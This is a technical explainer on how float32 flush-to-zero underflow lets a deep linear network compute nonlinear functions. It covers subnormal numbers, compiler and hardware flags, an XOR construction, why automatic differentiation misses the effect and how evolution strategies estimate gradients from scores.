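# Evolution strategies that exploit floating-point underflow to make linear networks nonlinear

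## Linear networks and floating-point numbers

A neural network built only from linear layers should compute only a linear function, however many layers it has. In *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), OpenAI researcher Jakob Foerster showed that this is no longer true in ordinary 32-bit computer arithmetic when the network works with numbers so small that the computer replaces some of them with zero. He trained a linear network using evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network and moves towards those that score better. The network recognised 96.7% of handwritten test digits, compared with 92% when trained in the usual way.

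The result depends on the difference between a network's nominal function and its implemented function. The nominal function is what the network's formula defines in exact arithmetic, with real numbers and no rounding. The implemented function is what the program computes on a particular machine with particular settings. For most networks the two agree closely enough that people write as if they were the same, which does little harm at ordinary scales.

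### Why stacked linear layers collapse into one

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers in a series of steps called layers. To produce one output, a layer multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the products and then adds one more number (the bias). Each output has its own weights and bias. If x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of biases, the layer computes Wx + b.

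An ordinary network then applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each of these outputs before passing it to the next layer. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A linear network has the layers but no activation functions. Mathematicians would call its function affine, because they reserve "linear" for the case without biases, but calling it linear is standard in machine learning.

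Without activation functions, two layers can do no more than one:

W2(W1x + b1) + b2
= (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2)

The second line is a single layer with weights W2W1 and biases W2b1 + b2. Repeating this step reduces a linear network of any depth to one layer. Foerster's network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units each and 10 outputs, for a total of 669,706 weights and biases. In exact arithmetic, a single layer with 7,850 weights and biases computes the same function.

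All of this was already known in 2017. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, started from the fact that a linear network gains no expressive power from depth, and studied such networks because their training is simple enough to solve with equations. They found that the training itself is nonlinear. The output depends on products of weights from different layers, so the error can barely change for a long time and then drop suddenly. Foerster's claim concerns the map from input to output, which Saxe and colleagues took to be linear throughout.

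A very small problem is enough to show what a linear network cannot do. XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a linear network computed it. Its function would have the form f(x1, x2) = w1x1 + w2x2 + c, and therefore

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = w1 + w2 + 2c = f(0,1) + f(1,0).

For XOR the left side has to be 0 and the right side 2, so no such function exists. Relaxing the demand does not help. Suppose f only had to exceed some threshold t when the answer is 1, and stay at or below t when the answer is 0. The left side would then be at most 2t and the right side more than 2t, although they are equal. (A linear network that loses tiny numbers to zero can compute XOR, which is one way to see that it is no longer linear.)

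A similar limit applies to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Foerster used. MNIST has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, hence the 784 inputs, and the task is to name the digit. The network gives each of the ten digits a score and picks the digit with the highest. If a linear network scores "3" highest on two different images, it must also score "3" highest on every blend of them, because the blend's scores are the same blend of the two images' scores. An activation function can remove this constraint, but extra linear layers cannot in exact arithmetic.

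### How float32 stores a number

The collapse proof assumes that a(b + c) equals ab + ac and that the grouping of a sum does not change its value. These rules hold exactly for real numbers but only approximately for floating-point numbers, and how good the approximation is depends on the magnitude of the numbers involved.

Foerster's network used float32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits: 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The engineering association IEEE (2019) defines the format in its standard for floating-point arithmetic. Let S be the sign bit, E the whole number in the exponent field and F the whole number in the fraction field. For E from 1 to 254, the value is

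(−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/2^23).

The chip maker NVIDIA uses −192 as an example in a white paper on floating-point numbers. It equals −1 × 2^7 × 1.5, so the sign bit is 1, the exponent field holds 7 + 127 = 134, and the fraction field stores the 0.5 in 1.5. Of the two remaining exponent codes, 255 marks infinities and "not a number" results, and 0 marks zero and a class of very small numbers explained below.

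Numbers that follow the formula are called normal numbers. The smallest positive one, m, has E = 1 and F = 0, which gives 2^-126, or about 1.2 × 10^-38.

Float32 has 2^23 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing doubles each time the exponent goes up by one. The spacing is 2^-23 (about 0.00000012) just above 1 and 2^-149 (about 1.4 × 10^-45) just above m.

Most results fall between two of these values. By default, the machine rounds to the nearest one, and in a tie it picks the one whose last bit is 0. IEEE requires every basic operation to behave as if the machine had found the exact result and then rounded it once. For a result in the normal range, the relative error is at most one part in 2^24, or about 17 million.

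Even this much rounding means that floating-point addition is not exactly associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). NVIDIA gives an example with three float32 numbers close to 2, 1 and 8. The sum depends on whether the first two or the last two are added first. Both answers are close to 11, and they differ only in the last bit, by about one part in 11.5 million. A difference this small would rarely change the answer of a digit classifier working with scores of ordinary size.

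### Subnormal numbers, underflow and flush to zero

If float32 had only zero and the normal numbers, there would be a hole around zero. From m, the next number up is 2^-149 away, while the next number down is zero itself, at a distance of 2^-126. The hole is 2^23 times as wide as the spacing on its far side, a factor of about 8.4 million. (OpenAI gives the factor as 2^20, which is eight times too small. The slip does not affect the argument, and the true figure makes the effect look larger.)

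The standard fills the hole with subnormal numbers, also known as denormal numbers. When the exponent field holds 0, the leading 1 in the formula disappears and the value becomes

(−1)^S × 2^-126 × F/2^23.

These values run from zero up to m in even steps of 2^-149, the same spacing as the normal numbers just above m. A normal number always has 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1, but a subnormal number is less precise, with fewer significant bits, down to a single bit for 2^-149. Underflow occurs when a result is too small to be a normal number. By default the machine rounds such a result to the nearest available value, which may be a subnormal number, zero or m.

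With subnormal numbers, addition near zero is exact. Every finite float32 number is a whole multiple of 2^-149, so the sum of any two is also a whole multiple of 2^-149, and every such multiple between −2m and 2m is a float32 number. Multiplication near zero can still cause rounding errors (half of 2^-149 rounds to zero), but only on the scale of 2^-149, which is millions of times smaller than m.

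Many programs give this up for speed. Flush to zero is a hardware or compiler setting that replaces subnormal numbers by zero, and it reopens the hole. Whether it acts on the numbers going into an operation, the numbers coming out, or both depends on the system:

| Setting | Subnormal inputs | Subnormal results |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour in the IEEE standard | kept | kept |
| "abruptUnderflow", an optional setting in the IEEE standard | kept | become zero |
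| FTZ flag alone, Intel processors | kept | become zero |
| DAZ flag alone, Intel processors | become zero | kept |
| FTZ and DAZ flags together, Intel processors | become zero | become zero |
| ".ftz" modifier, NVIDIA graphics processors | become zero | become zero |

The two flags come from Intel's *Set the FTZ and DAZ Flags* (2025), where FTZ stands for "flush to zero" and DAZ for "denormals are zero". The last row comes from NVIDIA's manual for PTX, the low-level instruction language of its graphics processors (GPUs). In PTX, a single modifier on a float32 instruction flushes both inputs and results and preserves their sign, so a tiny negative number becomes −0. Arm processors also have a control register that determines whether both inputs and outputs are flushed, according to *The many ways of converting FP32 to FP16*.

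Programmers may never choose these settings themselves. On all but the oldest NVIDIA chips, float32 instructions keep subnormal numbers unless the programmer or the compiler asks for flushing. By default, Intel's compiler sets both flags when the program starts, at every optimisation level except the lowest, even though Intel warns that the flags are incompatible with the IEEE standard. Two builds of the same source code can therefore implement different functions. Foerster wrote the network in TensorFlow, a software library. OpenAI reports that TensorFlow's developers compiled its own GPU operations with flushing switched on.

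### Sums that depend on their order

Once flushing is on, associativity can fail by more than the last bit. OpenAI gives the example a = 2.5m, b = −1.6m and c = m, whose exact sum is 1.9m.

- Adding a and b first gives 0.9m. This is smaller than m, so the machine replaces it by zero, and adding c gives m.
- Adding b and c first gives −0.6m. The machine replaces this by zero too, and adding a gives 2.5m.

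One order gives a little over half the true sum, and the other overshoots it by nearly a third. All three starting numbers are normal, and only the intermediate sum is subnormal, so the example works whether the machine flushes inputs, results or both. If the machine keeps subnormal numbers, both orders give 1.9m. (Float32 cannot hold 1.6m exactly, because 1.6 has no finite binary expansion, but the nearest stored value is off by less than one part in ten million.)

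The post's second example breaks the rule that (a + b) × c equals a × c + b × c. It takes a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m. The sum a + b is 0.9m, which becomes zero, so the left side is 0, while the right side is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. This example is more fragile than the first because a and b are themselves subnormal. It works as printed on a machine that flushes only results. If the machine also flushes inputs, as an NVIDIA GPU does when running instructions with the ".ftz" modifier, a and b are set to zero first and both sides are 0.

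Using normal inputs fixes the example. With a = 2.5m, b = −1.6m and c = 1/m = 2^126, the sum a + b still becomes zero under any of the flushing settings, so (a + b) × c is 0. The separate products, a × c = 2.5 and b × c = −1.6, are too large to be flushed, and they add up to 0.9.

This calculation is also a two-layer linear network. The first layer adds its two inputs, and the second multiplies the sum by 2^126. Collapsing them as in the proof gives a single layer in which both weights are 2^126, and in exact arithmetic the two versions give the same output for every input. With flushing on, however, the inputs 2.5m and −1.6m give 0 in the two-layer version and 0.9 in the single layer.

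## How flushing small numbers to zero makes a linear layer nonlinear

Foerster's network deliberately uses the gap between 0 and 0.9 in that last example. Its code shrinks the numbers inside the network until they lie on both sides of m, the smallest normal number. The machine then replaces some of them with zero, and which ones it replaces depends on the image.

### The published code, line by line

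Let W1, W2 and W3 stand for the weights of the three layers and b1, b2 and b3 for their biases. The code that OpenAI published then comes down to three lines:

h1 = (W1x + b1) / 2^125

h2 = W2h1 + b2 / 2^125

o = (W3h2 + b3 / 2^125) × 2^125

Here x is the image, h1 and h2 are the two hidden layers, and o is the list of ten scores. In exact arithmetic, the powers of two cancel, leaving an ordinary three-layer linear network.

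The first line multiplies and adds at ordinary scale, then divides the finished sum by 2^125, which is about 4.3 × 10^37. A sum of 1 becomes 2^-125, or 2m. Dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent, so this step loses no precision as long as the result is still a normal number.

In the second line, h1 is already tiny and stays tiny when multiplied by weights of ordinary size. The code still has to shrink the biases, because a bias of 0.1 would otherwise be about 37 orders of magnitude larger than the other terms in the sum. The third line does the same, then multiplies by 2^125 to bring the scores back to ordinary size.

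Numbers such as 2^-125 are awkward to think about, so it helps to express every value inside the network as a multiple of 2^-125. In these normalised units, a hidden value of 2^-125 is 1, and m is 1/2.

### The effective activation function

Two pieces of software share the work, and they treat subnormal numbers differently. Matrix multiplication, which computes products such as W2h1, goes to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for linear algebra. According to OpenAI, cuBLAS keeps subnormals by default. TensorFlow's own operations, which here do the dividing, the adding of biases and the final multiplying, flush them. A matrix product therefore reaches TensorFlow complete, with even its smallest contributions included, and the flush acts on the finished sum. In normalised units, its effect on a sum z is

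F(z) = z if |z| ≥ 1/2,

F(z) = 0 if |z| < 1/2.

This is the network's activation function, although the code never defines one. Engineers use the same function to remove noise from signals and call it hard thresholding. Like ReLU, it sets some values to zero and leaves the others unchanged, but it treats positive and negative numbers alike and has a jump at the threshold. A sum of 0.49 becomes 0, while a sum of 0.5 stays 0.5.

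F acts at three points in the code:

1. The division by 2^125 at the end of the first layer. A sum of 0.4 would become 0.8m, so the machine stores zero.
2. The addition of the biases in the second layer.
3. The addition of the biases in the output layer, where any score between −1/2 and 1/2 becomes zero.

The final multiplication by 2^125 also flushes subnormal numbers, but none are left by then. Flushing at the third point, after the ten scores are computed, can do little for recognition because F never decreases as z grows. It can create ties but cannot put a lower score above a higher one, so any real gain has to come from the two hidden layers.

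Dividing by 2^k puts the threshold at 2^(k − 126), so 2^125 gives a threshold of 1/2. Using 2^126 would raise it to 1, and using 2^100 would lower it to about 0.000000015, too low to matter. In float64, the 64-bit format, the same code would be linear for practical purposes because the smallest normal number is 2^-1022, far below anything in this network.

In principle, F is enough to approximate almost any other function. Suppose we shrink the weights of a unit in the first layer by a large factor and set its bias to 1/2. Its sum is now 1/2 plus a small amount that depends on the image. If that amount is negative, the machine stores zero; otherwise, it stores a value close to 1/2. The unit now acts as an on/off switch. By a classical theorem, weighted sums of enough such switches can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that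 training can find the right weights.

### Biases in the later layers

That construction relies on a first-layer bias, which behaves normally because the code adds it before dividing. In the second and third layers, however, the code divides the biases by 2^125 before adding them. This division is also a TensorFlow operation, so any bias strictly between −1/2 and 1/2 becomes zero.

The published code initializes all biases to zero. A bias in a later layer therefore does not affect the output until training has moved it by at least 1/2, which is eight times the typical initial weight size of 1/16 in those layers.

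Larger biases survive, but they do not simply add to the sum, because a flushing addition on NVIDIA's chips flushes its inputs too. If s is the matrix product and b the bias, both in normalised units, the layer computes

F(F(s) + F(b)).

With s = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the exact sum is 0.9. The machine flushes s to zero before adding, so it stores 0.6, whereas a machine that flushed only results would store 0.9. A bias of 1 makes the function asymmetric. Every s strictly between −1/2 and 1/2 gives 1, and every s strictly between −3/2 and −1/2 gives 0.

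Where the bias is zero, flushing the inputs makes no difference: the layer computes F(F(s)), which is the same as F(s).

### A linear network that computes XOR

XOR, which no linear function can compute, needs only two hidden units and no biases. Both units add the inputs x and y, and one of them also divides the sum by 4:

g = (x + y) / 2^125

h = ((x + y) / 4) / 2^125

output = (g − 4h) × 2^125

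In normalised units the output is x + y − 4h. Exact arithmetic makes 4h equal to x + y, so the nominal function is 0 for every input, and the single layer equivalent to this network has two weights of zero. The machine computes something else:

| x, y | g, normalised | h before flushing | h after flushing, normalised | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2^-127 | 0 | 1 |
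| 0, 1 | 1 | 2^-127 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2^-126 | 1/2 | 0 |

When exactly one input is 1, h should be 2^-127. That is half of m, so the machine stores zero, nothing cancels g, and the output is 1. When both inputs are 1, h is 2^-126, which equals m. That is a normal number, so it is not flushed to zero, and 4h cancels g completely. Every nonzero value in the calculation is a power of two, which float32 stores exactly, so ordinary rounding does not affect the result.

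The same network also fails to double its output when its input doubles, as a linear function with no biases would. It outputs 1 for the input (1, 0) but 0 for (2, 0). For positive x + y, the network outputs the sum unchanged if 1/2 ≤ x + y < 2 and outputs 0 otherwise.

If the machine keeps subnormal numbers, it stores 2^-127 exactly and the output is 0 in all four rows.

### How many units the machine flushes before training

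The XOR example uses hand-picked weights, while the digit network starts from random ones. The fraction of the digit network's units that fall below the threshold can be estimated from the code. The network would start out close to linear if nearly all of its units stayed above the threshold, and almost no information would get through if nearly all of them fell below it.

OpenAI does not give the range of the pixel values, so the estimate assumes that they run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a common convention. Over the MNIST training set, the pixels then have a mean of about 0.131 and a standard deviation of about 0.308, so the average squared pixel value is 0.131² + 0.308², or about 0.112.

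The code draws each first-layer weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/784. For a given image, the sum in a first-layer unit is then also normally distributed, and its variance is 2/784 times the sum of the 784 squared pixels. For an average image this gives

variance = (2/784) × 784 × 0.112 = 0.224,

and a standard deviation of 0.473. The threshold of 1/2 lies 1.06 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution has about 71% of its probability within that distance. The machine therefore flushes roughly 70% of the first hidden layer.

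The flushed units have the smallest values and hold only 23% of the layer's sum of squares, so flushing them reduces the average squared value from 0.224 to 0.77 × 0.224 = 0.173. The second layer has 512 inputs and weights with variance 2/512, so its sums have variance 2 × 0.173 = 0.346 and a standard deviation of 0.589. The threshold is now 0.85 standard deviations from zero, so the machine flushes about 60% of the units. The same calculation gives 48% for the ten output scores.

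These figures are for an average image. A thin "1" has few bright pixels, so its sums are smaller and the machine flushes more of them. Other conventions for the pixels change the picture a great deal:

| Pixel values | First hidden layer flushed | Second hidden layer flushed | Output scores flushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 71% | 60% | 48% |
| Shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 | 28% | 20% | 14% |
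| 0 to 255, as in the original image files | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, the network is strongly nonlinear from the start, and a substantial part of the signal still gets through. With raw values from 0 to 255, it would start out almost perfectly linear, and training would have to shrink its weights before the flush had much effect. Anyone who repeats the experiment therefore has to pay attention to input scaling, a detail that would hardly seem worth reporting for an ordinary network.

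### Why subnormal numbers have to be off, and where they have to stay on

The effect comes from flushing subnormal numbers to zero, not from the subnormals themselves, so float32 is not nonlinear near zero in this way on every machine. This is easy to miss in OpenAI's post, which says that float32 maps numbers below the smallest representable one to zero and illustrates this with m as the smallest number. That description is true only with flushing on. The post's next paragraph mentions subnormals as an exception and explains that TensorFlow switches them off, but the IEEE standard includes them by default.

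If every operation kept subnormals, the values below m would be multiples of 2^-149, a step of 2^-24 (about 0.00000006) in normalised units. Rounding to the nearest step causes an error of at most half a step. Flushing can cause an error of almost 1/2, about 17 million times as large. A sum in the second layer has 512 terms, and for sums of the size estimated above, the total rounding error would stay below 0.0001 even if every error had the same sign. The network would be about as close to linear as the same network at ordinary scale, though not exactly linear.

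Keeping subnormals removes the nonlinearity at 2^-126 but leaves another near 2^-149, where the gaps between adjacent numbers are as large as the numbers themselves. If the code divided by 2^149 instead of 2^125, storing a value would in effect round z to the nearest whole number, and the activation function would be a staircase. The code would have to divide in two stages, because float32's largest number is just under 2^128. Foerster's network works at a scale 2^24 times larger, where the steps are too small to matter.

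Matrix multiplication, by contrast, must not flush small results to zero, at least with the published starting weights. A surviving hidden value is typically around 1 in normalised units and a weight in the next layer around 1/16, so a typical product is far below the threshold of 1/2, and a sum can reach it only by adding many such products. If the matrix multiplication flushed its results at each step, each small product would leave the running total below 1/2, and the machine would reset it to zero before adding the next. Only a single product of at least 1/2 would avoid this. Even with an unusually large hidden value of 1.5, that requires a weight more than five standard deviations from zero. The second hidden layer would almost certainly be zero for nearly every image, and so would all ten scores.

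The same three lines of code can therefore behave in three ways. The network is almost linear if every operation keeps subnormals, and it starts out dead if every operation flushes them. Foerster's version falls between the two because cuBLAS and TensorFlow had different subnormal settings.

### Settings in compilers and machine-learning software

TensorFlow's developers chose to turn flushing on. NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, leaves it off by default, according to the current manual. The option "--ftz=true" turns it on, as does "--use_fast_math", which also makes division and square roots faster but less accurate. A programmer who only wants speed may therefore get flushing without explicitly asking for it. If compiled with nvcc's defaults, the element-wise operations in Foerster's code would keep subnormals and the network would be almost linear.

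NVIDIA's *PTX ISA, Release 8.7* defines what a flushing instruction does in the same words as the manual from the time of the experiment. It also extends the ".ftz" modifier to newer instructions that add or multiply two pairs of float32 numbers at once. Basic float64 arithmetic, such as addition and multiplication, has no such modifier and always keeps subnormals.

Another compiler setting can change which numbers the machine flushes. By default, nvcc may merge a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, which computes a × b + c and rounds only at the end. Suppose that a × b is 0.4m and c is 1.2m, with flushing on. As separate instructions, the multiplication gives zero and the addition then gives 1.2m. The merged instruction never stores the product, so the product isn't flushed and the result is 1.6m. In Foerster's code, the matrix multiplication and the addition of the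 biases are separate operations, so the machine stores the sum in between. Software that fused the two could compute a slightly different function whenever a bias was too large to be flushed.

On ordinary processors, the flags usually apply to all the arithmetic a program does while they are set, which could produce the dead version of the network. The source code of TensorFlow (2015) contains a helper that switches on both FTZ and DAZ, Intel's flags for results and inputs. Any matrix multiplication that runs while the helper is active also flushes subnormals to zero. The helper works only on Intel and AMD's x86 processors, and only those with the SSE3 instructions. It does nothing on Arm processors. TensorFlow also has a helper that switches both flags off, for code that needs subnormals.

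PyTorch, another widely used machine-learning library, gives the programmer a switch for ordinary processors. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.set_flush_denormal* covers both x86 processors with SSE3 and 64-bit Arm processors. The function returns True only if the system supports flushing and the change succeeded. The example in the documentation stores the float64 number 10^-323, which comes back as zero with the switch on and as about 9.9 × 10^-324 with it off. (The small discrepancy in the second case is the coarse spacing of subnormal numbers at work.)

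Flushing can also be built into particular instructions. According to PyTorch, the matrix instructions on AMD's Instinct MI200 graphics processors flush both inputs and outputs for two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, but not for float32 or float64. For the 16-bit formats, this reverses the 2017 arrangement, because the matrix multiplication itself flushes. In FP16, flushing also affects larger numbers, since the smallest normal number is 2^-14, or about 0.00006. BF16 has the same exponent range as float32, so its threshold is still 2^-126.

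Intel's *ftz, Qftz* (2026) notes that the compiler's flushing option has no effect on optimisation at compile time. The flags control the processor while the program runs, but a compiler often evaluates constant expressions in advance. In the same program, an expression such as 2^-125 / 4 could therefore keep its subnormal value if the compiler evaluates it and become zero if the processor does.

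## Why backpropagation misses the effect and evolution strategies can use it

Improving a network requires information about how its score changes when a weight changes slightly. Backpropagation calculates this by applying the chain rule backwards through the network's formula. The formula of Foerster's network contains no flush, and OpenAI concludes that training a network to exploit the effect with backpropagation would be "difficult or impossible". Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the problem because they use only the scores. The argument for ES is sound, but the conclusion about backpropagation is too strong, because a programmer can supply a slope that accounts for the flush. Researchers were already doing this for similar functions in 2017.

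### Three slopes for one unit

Take a single hidden unit whose sum is z, in normalised units. The machine outputs F(z), which is 0 if |z| < 1/2 and z otherwise. There are three reasonable answers to the question of how steeply the output rises with z:

- The **reported slope** is the one that automatic differentiation uses. (This is the software that carries out backpropagation.) It comes from the formula and is 1 for every z.
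- The **pointwise slope** is the slope of the implemented function at exactly that z. It is 0 for a flushed unit and 1 for a surviving one. At the thresholds the function jumps and has no slope.
- The **averaged slope** is the slope of the average output over many copies of the unit, each with its own random noise added to z.

The averaged slope has two parts. Let the noise be s × v, where v comes from a standard normal distribution, and raise z by a tiny amount. In the copies that the machine does not flush, the output rises by the same amount. A few other copies cross a threshold, and their output jumps by 1/2. (At the lower threshold the output goes from −1/2 to 0, which is also a rise.) Therefore

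averaged slope = P(|z + sv| ≥ 1/2) + (1/2) × [p(1/2) + p(−1/2)],

where P is a probability and p is the probability density of the noisy sum.

With s = 0.2 and z = 0.4, a copy survives if v is at least 0.5, which has a probability of 0.31. The density at 1/2 is 1.76, and half of that is 0.88. The lower threshold is too far away to matter, so the averaged slope is 0.31 + 0.88 = 1.19.

| z | Reported slope | Pointwise slope | Averaged slope (s = 0.2) | Part from surviving copies | Part from jumps |
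|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The jump accounts for most of the averaged slope at or below the threshold: 86% at z = 0.1, 74% at z = 0.4 and 67% at z = 0.5.

Adding noise and averaging the pointwise slopes would therefore not be enough. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) uses that approach for ReLU. A ReLU unit that outputs zero normally passes no gradient back, but noise occasionally switches it on, and its weights then receive a gradient. This works because ReLU has a kink but no jump. The flushed unit does have a jump, and at z = 0.4 the same procedure would give a slope of 0.31 instead of 1.19.

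### What automatic differentiation computes

Automatic differentiation uses a stored rule to get the derivative of each operation in a program, then multiplies the derivatives together. For a linear layer, the rule is to multiply by the layer's weights. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) gives this rule for floating-point networks. The forward pass rounds after every operation, but automatic differentiation still uses the weight matrix as the layer's derivative, whatever the rounding did. The computed gradient can therefore depend on the order of the operations as well as on the function they compute.

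The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) warns that automatic differentiation differentiates the program as written, which may be a poor guide to the ideal function behind it. With the flush, the software instead differentiates something close to the ideal function, while the machine computes a different one. Both problems can arise because automatic differentiation works at a chosen level of abstraction and assumes that the operations at that level are accurate, as *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) explains. Two functions can have nearly the same value at every input and still have completely different derivatives.

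Differentiating the low-level computation is not always an improvement. If a library computes sine from a lookup table, differentiating the table gives a slope of zero almost everywhere. Similarly, a differentiation tool that accounted for the flush to zero would report the slope at each point and miss the jumps.

Hückelheim and colleagues give a similar example, in which approximating an integral by adding up samples turns a smooth ramp into a staircase. Automatic differentiation of the staircase gives zero almost everywhere, however fine the steps are. Finite differences compare the function's values at two separate points, so they approach the slope of the ramp as the steps get finer. ES also compares values at separate points, so it can detect a jump.

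Backpropagation through Foerster's code would still use some information about the flush. The gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by an error signal from the later layers. That input is the stored value, which is zero for a flushed unit, so the unit correctly adds nothing to the gradients of its outgoing weights. But the error signal passes back through the flushed unit unchanged, as if a slight change in z would reach the output.

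Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by 2^125 before dividing it in the first layer, so the signal itself does not underflow. An error of 1 becomes 2^125, which is within a factor of 8 of the largest float32 number, and summing errors over a large batch could cause an overflow.

### Smaller errors in ordinary networks

Rounding can also affect backpropagation in ordinary networks. ReLU has no slope at zero, so libraries have to assign one, usually 0. In exact arithmetic the choice almost never matters. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained two identical ReLU networks on MNIST with the same batches, setting the slope at zero to 0 in one and 1 in the other. The weights stayed identical until step 65, when a sum in the first hidden layer came out as exactly zero and the weights diverged.

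They also drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers and ran all of MNIST through each. The choice of slope changed the gradient on at least one batch for 40% of the sets in 32-bit arithmetic, 100% in 16-bit and 0% in 64-bit. These changes were rare within each run (0.0002% of batches in 32-bit), but the median change was 25 times the size of the original gradient. Flushing makes exact zeros far more common. By the earlier estimate, about 70% of the digit network's first hidden layer is exactly zero at the start.

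*Software-based Automatic Differentiation is Flawed* (2023) gives another example, in which rounding removes part of a small term γ² from the sum 4 + 4γ + γ². The computed derivative is then about 2 − α, where α is the fraction of the term that survives, so losing the whole term gives a derivative of about 2 instead of 1.

*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) proves that if every layer has biases, automatic differentiation gives the true derivative wherever the network has one. The theorem restricts the weights to machine-representable numbers but otherwise treats the network as a function on real numbers, and it assumes continuous activation functions. It doesn't cover the flush, because F is discontinuous and arises from the floating-point arithmetic that the theorem leaves out. For Foerster's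 network, the theorem guarantees only that automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative of the nominal function.

### How evolution strategies estimate a gradient from scores

ES replaces the score of one network with the average score of many slightly different networks. Let μ be the list of all weights and biases, f the score (higher is better), v a list of independent standard normal numbers of the same length, and σ the size of the perturbations. ES tries to increase

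J(μ) = E[f(μ + σv)],

where E is the average over v. Put another way, J is the integral of f(x) × p(x), where p is now the normal density centred on μ with standard deviation σ. Moving μ moves p but leaves f alone, so only p has to be differentiated. The derivative of p(x) with respect to μ is p(x) × (x − μ)/σ². Since x − μ = σv, this gives

gradient of J = (1/σ) E[v f(μ + σv)].

No derivative of f appears. As Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out, J is smooth even if f has jumps, as long as the averages exist. (Foerster is one of the senior authors of that paper.)

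In practice it helps to use each v twice, once with each sign. Both signs are equally likely, so the gradient is also

(1/2σ) E[v (f(μ + σv) − f(μ − σv))].

The subtraction removes whatever the two scores have in common. Without it, a score that was always about 2 would add random noise of about 2v/σ to every estimate.

One training step then looks like this:

1. Draw n random lists v1, ..., vn. For Foerster's network, each contains 669,706 numbers.
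2. For each list, compute the score of the network with weights μ + σvi and with weights μ − σvi, on a batch of images.
3. Multiply each vi by the difference between its two scores, add up the results and divide by 2nσ.
4. Move μ a small distance in the resulting direction.

The single unit shows how this picks up the jump. Suppose z = 0.4 and the perturbation moves it by 0.2 each way. One copy has z = 0.6 and outputs 0.6, and the other has z = 0.2 and outputs 0. The output changes by 0.6 over a distance of 0.4, a slope of 1.5. If the perturbation moves z by only 0.05 each way, both copies output 0 and the slope is 0. The average slope over all perturbations, with larger ones weighted more, is 1.19.

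These steps don't require the programmer to know how the machine computes the score from the weights. Flushing, the order of additions and each library's settings all affect the score, so they also affect the estimate.

Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which the engineer James Spall published in 1992. It also compares the scores at two opposite points, but it divides the difference by each entry of the perturbation instead of multiplying. If every entry is +1 or −1, the two methods' estimates differ only by a constant factor. With Gaussian noise, division would sometimes produce huge values, because some entries are close to zero.

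### What the estimate costs in noise

ES updates all 669,706 weights and biases using only one number from each pair of runs, the difference between their scores, so the gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose the score is almost linear over the range of the perturbations and has gradient g. A single pair gives the estimate v(v·g), where v is the pair's vector of standard normal noise and v·g is the sum of the products of the two vectors' entries. This estimate equals g on average, but for d parameters its expected squared error is (d + 1) times the squared length of g. In Foerster's network, the error is therefore typically about 818 times as long as the gradient.

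Averaging over n pairs divides the squared error by n. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient takes about 670,000 pairs, or 1.34 million runs of the network on a batch, for a single step. The same number of runs would be enough to nudge every weight up and down separately, which avoids the random error. ES saves work only because training doesn't need accurate gradients. The errors point in nearly random directions and largely cancel over thousands of small steps, while the useful part of each estimate adds up.

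Lenc, Elsen and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods*, measured how far this goes on MNIST. Their networks were convolutional, and their version of ES also adjusted the size of the noise for each weight. After 10,000 steps, the test accuracies were:

| Parameters | ES, 1,000 copies per step | ES, 10,000 copies per step | ES, 50,000 copies per step | Backpropagation |
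|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 30,000 | 98.57% | 99.13% | 99.16% | 99.04% |
| about 500,000 | 97.36% | 98.84% | 99.08% | 99.28% |
| about 3 million | 96.54% | 98.74% | 98.81% | 99.33% |

The middle network is the closest in size to Foerster's. It reached 97.36% with one copy for every 500 parameters, far fewer than an accurate gradient would need. But using 1,000 copies for 10,000 steps still takes 10 million runs on a batch, and using 50,000 copies takes 500 million. Backpropagation needed 10,000 steps, each taking only a few times as much compute as one run. Lenc and colleagues call ES "computationally impractical (although possible)" for weights that backpropagation can train. They also found that accuracy is a worse score to optimise than log-likelihood, which rises with the network's confidence in the right answer, because accuracy on a small batch can change only in jumps.

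Much of the computation goes into generating and applying a separate random perturbation to the weights of each copy. Sarkar and colleagues reduce this work by building each perturbation from two thin matrices, which let them use more than a million copies per step when training a language model.

### Why the size of the perturbations matters

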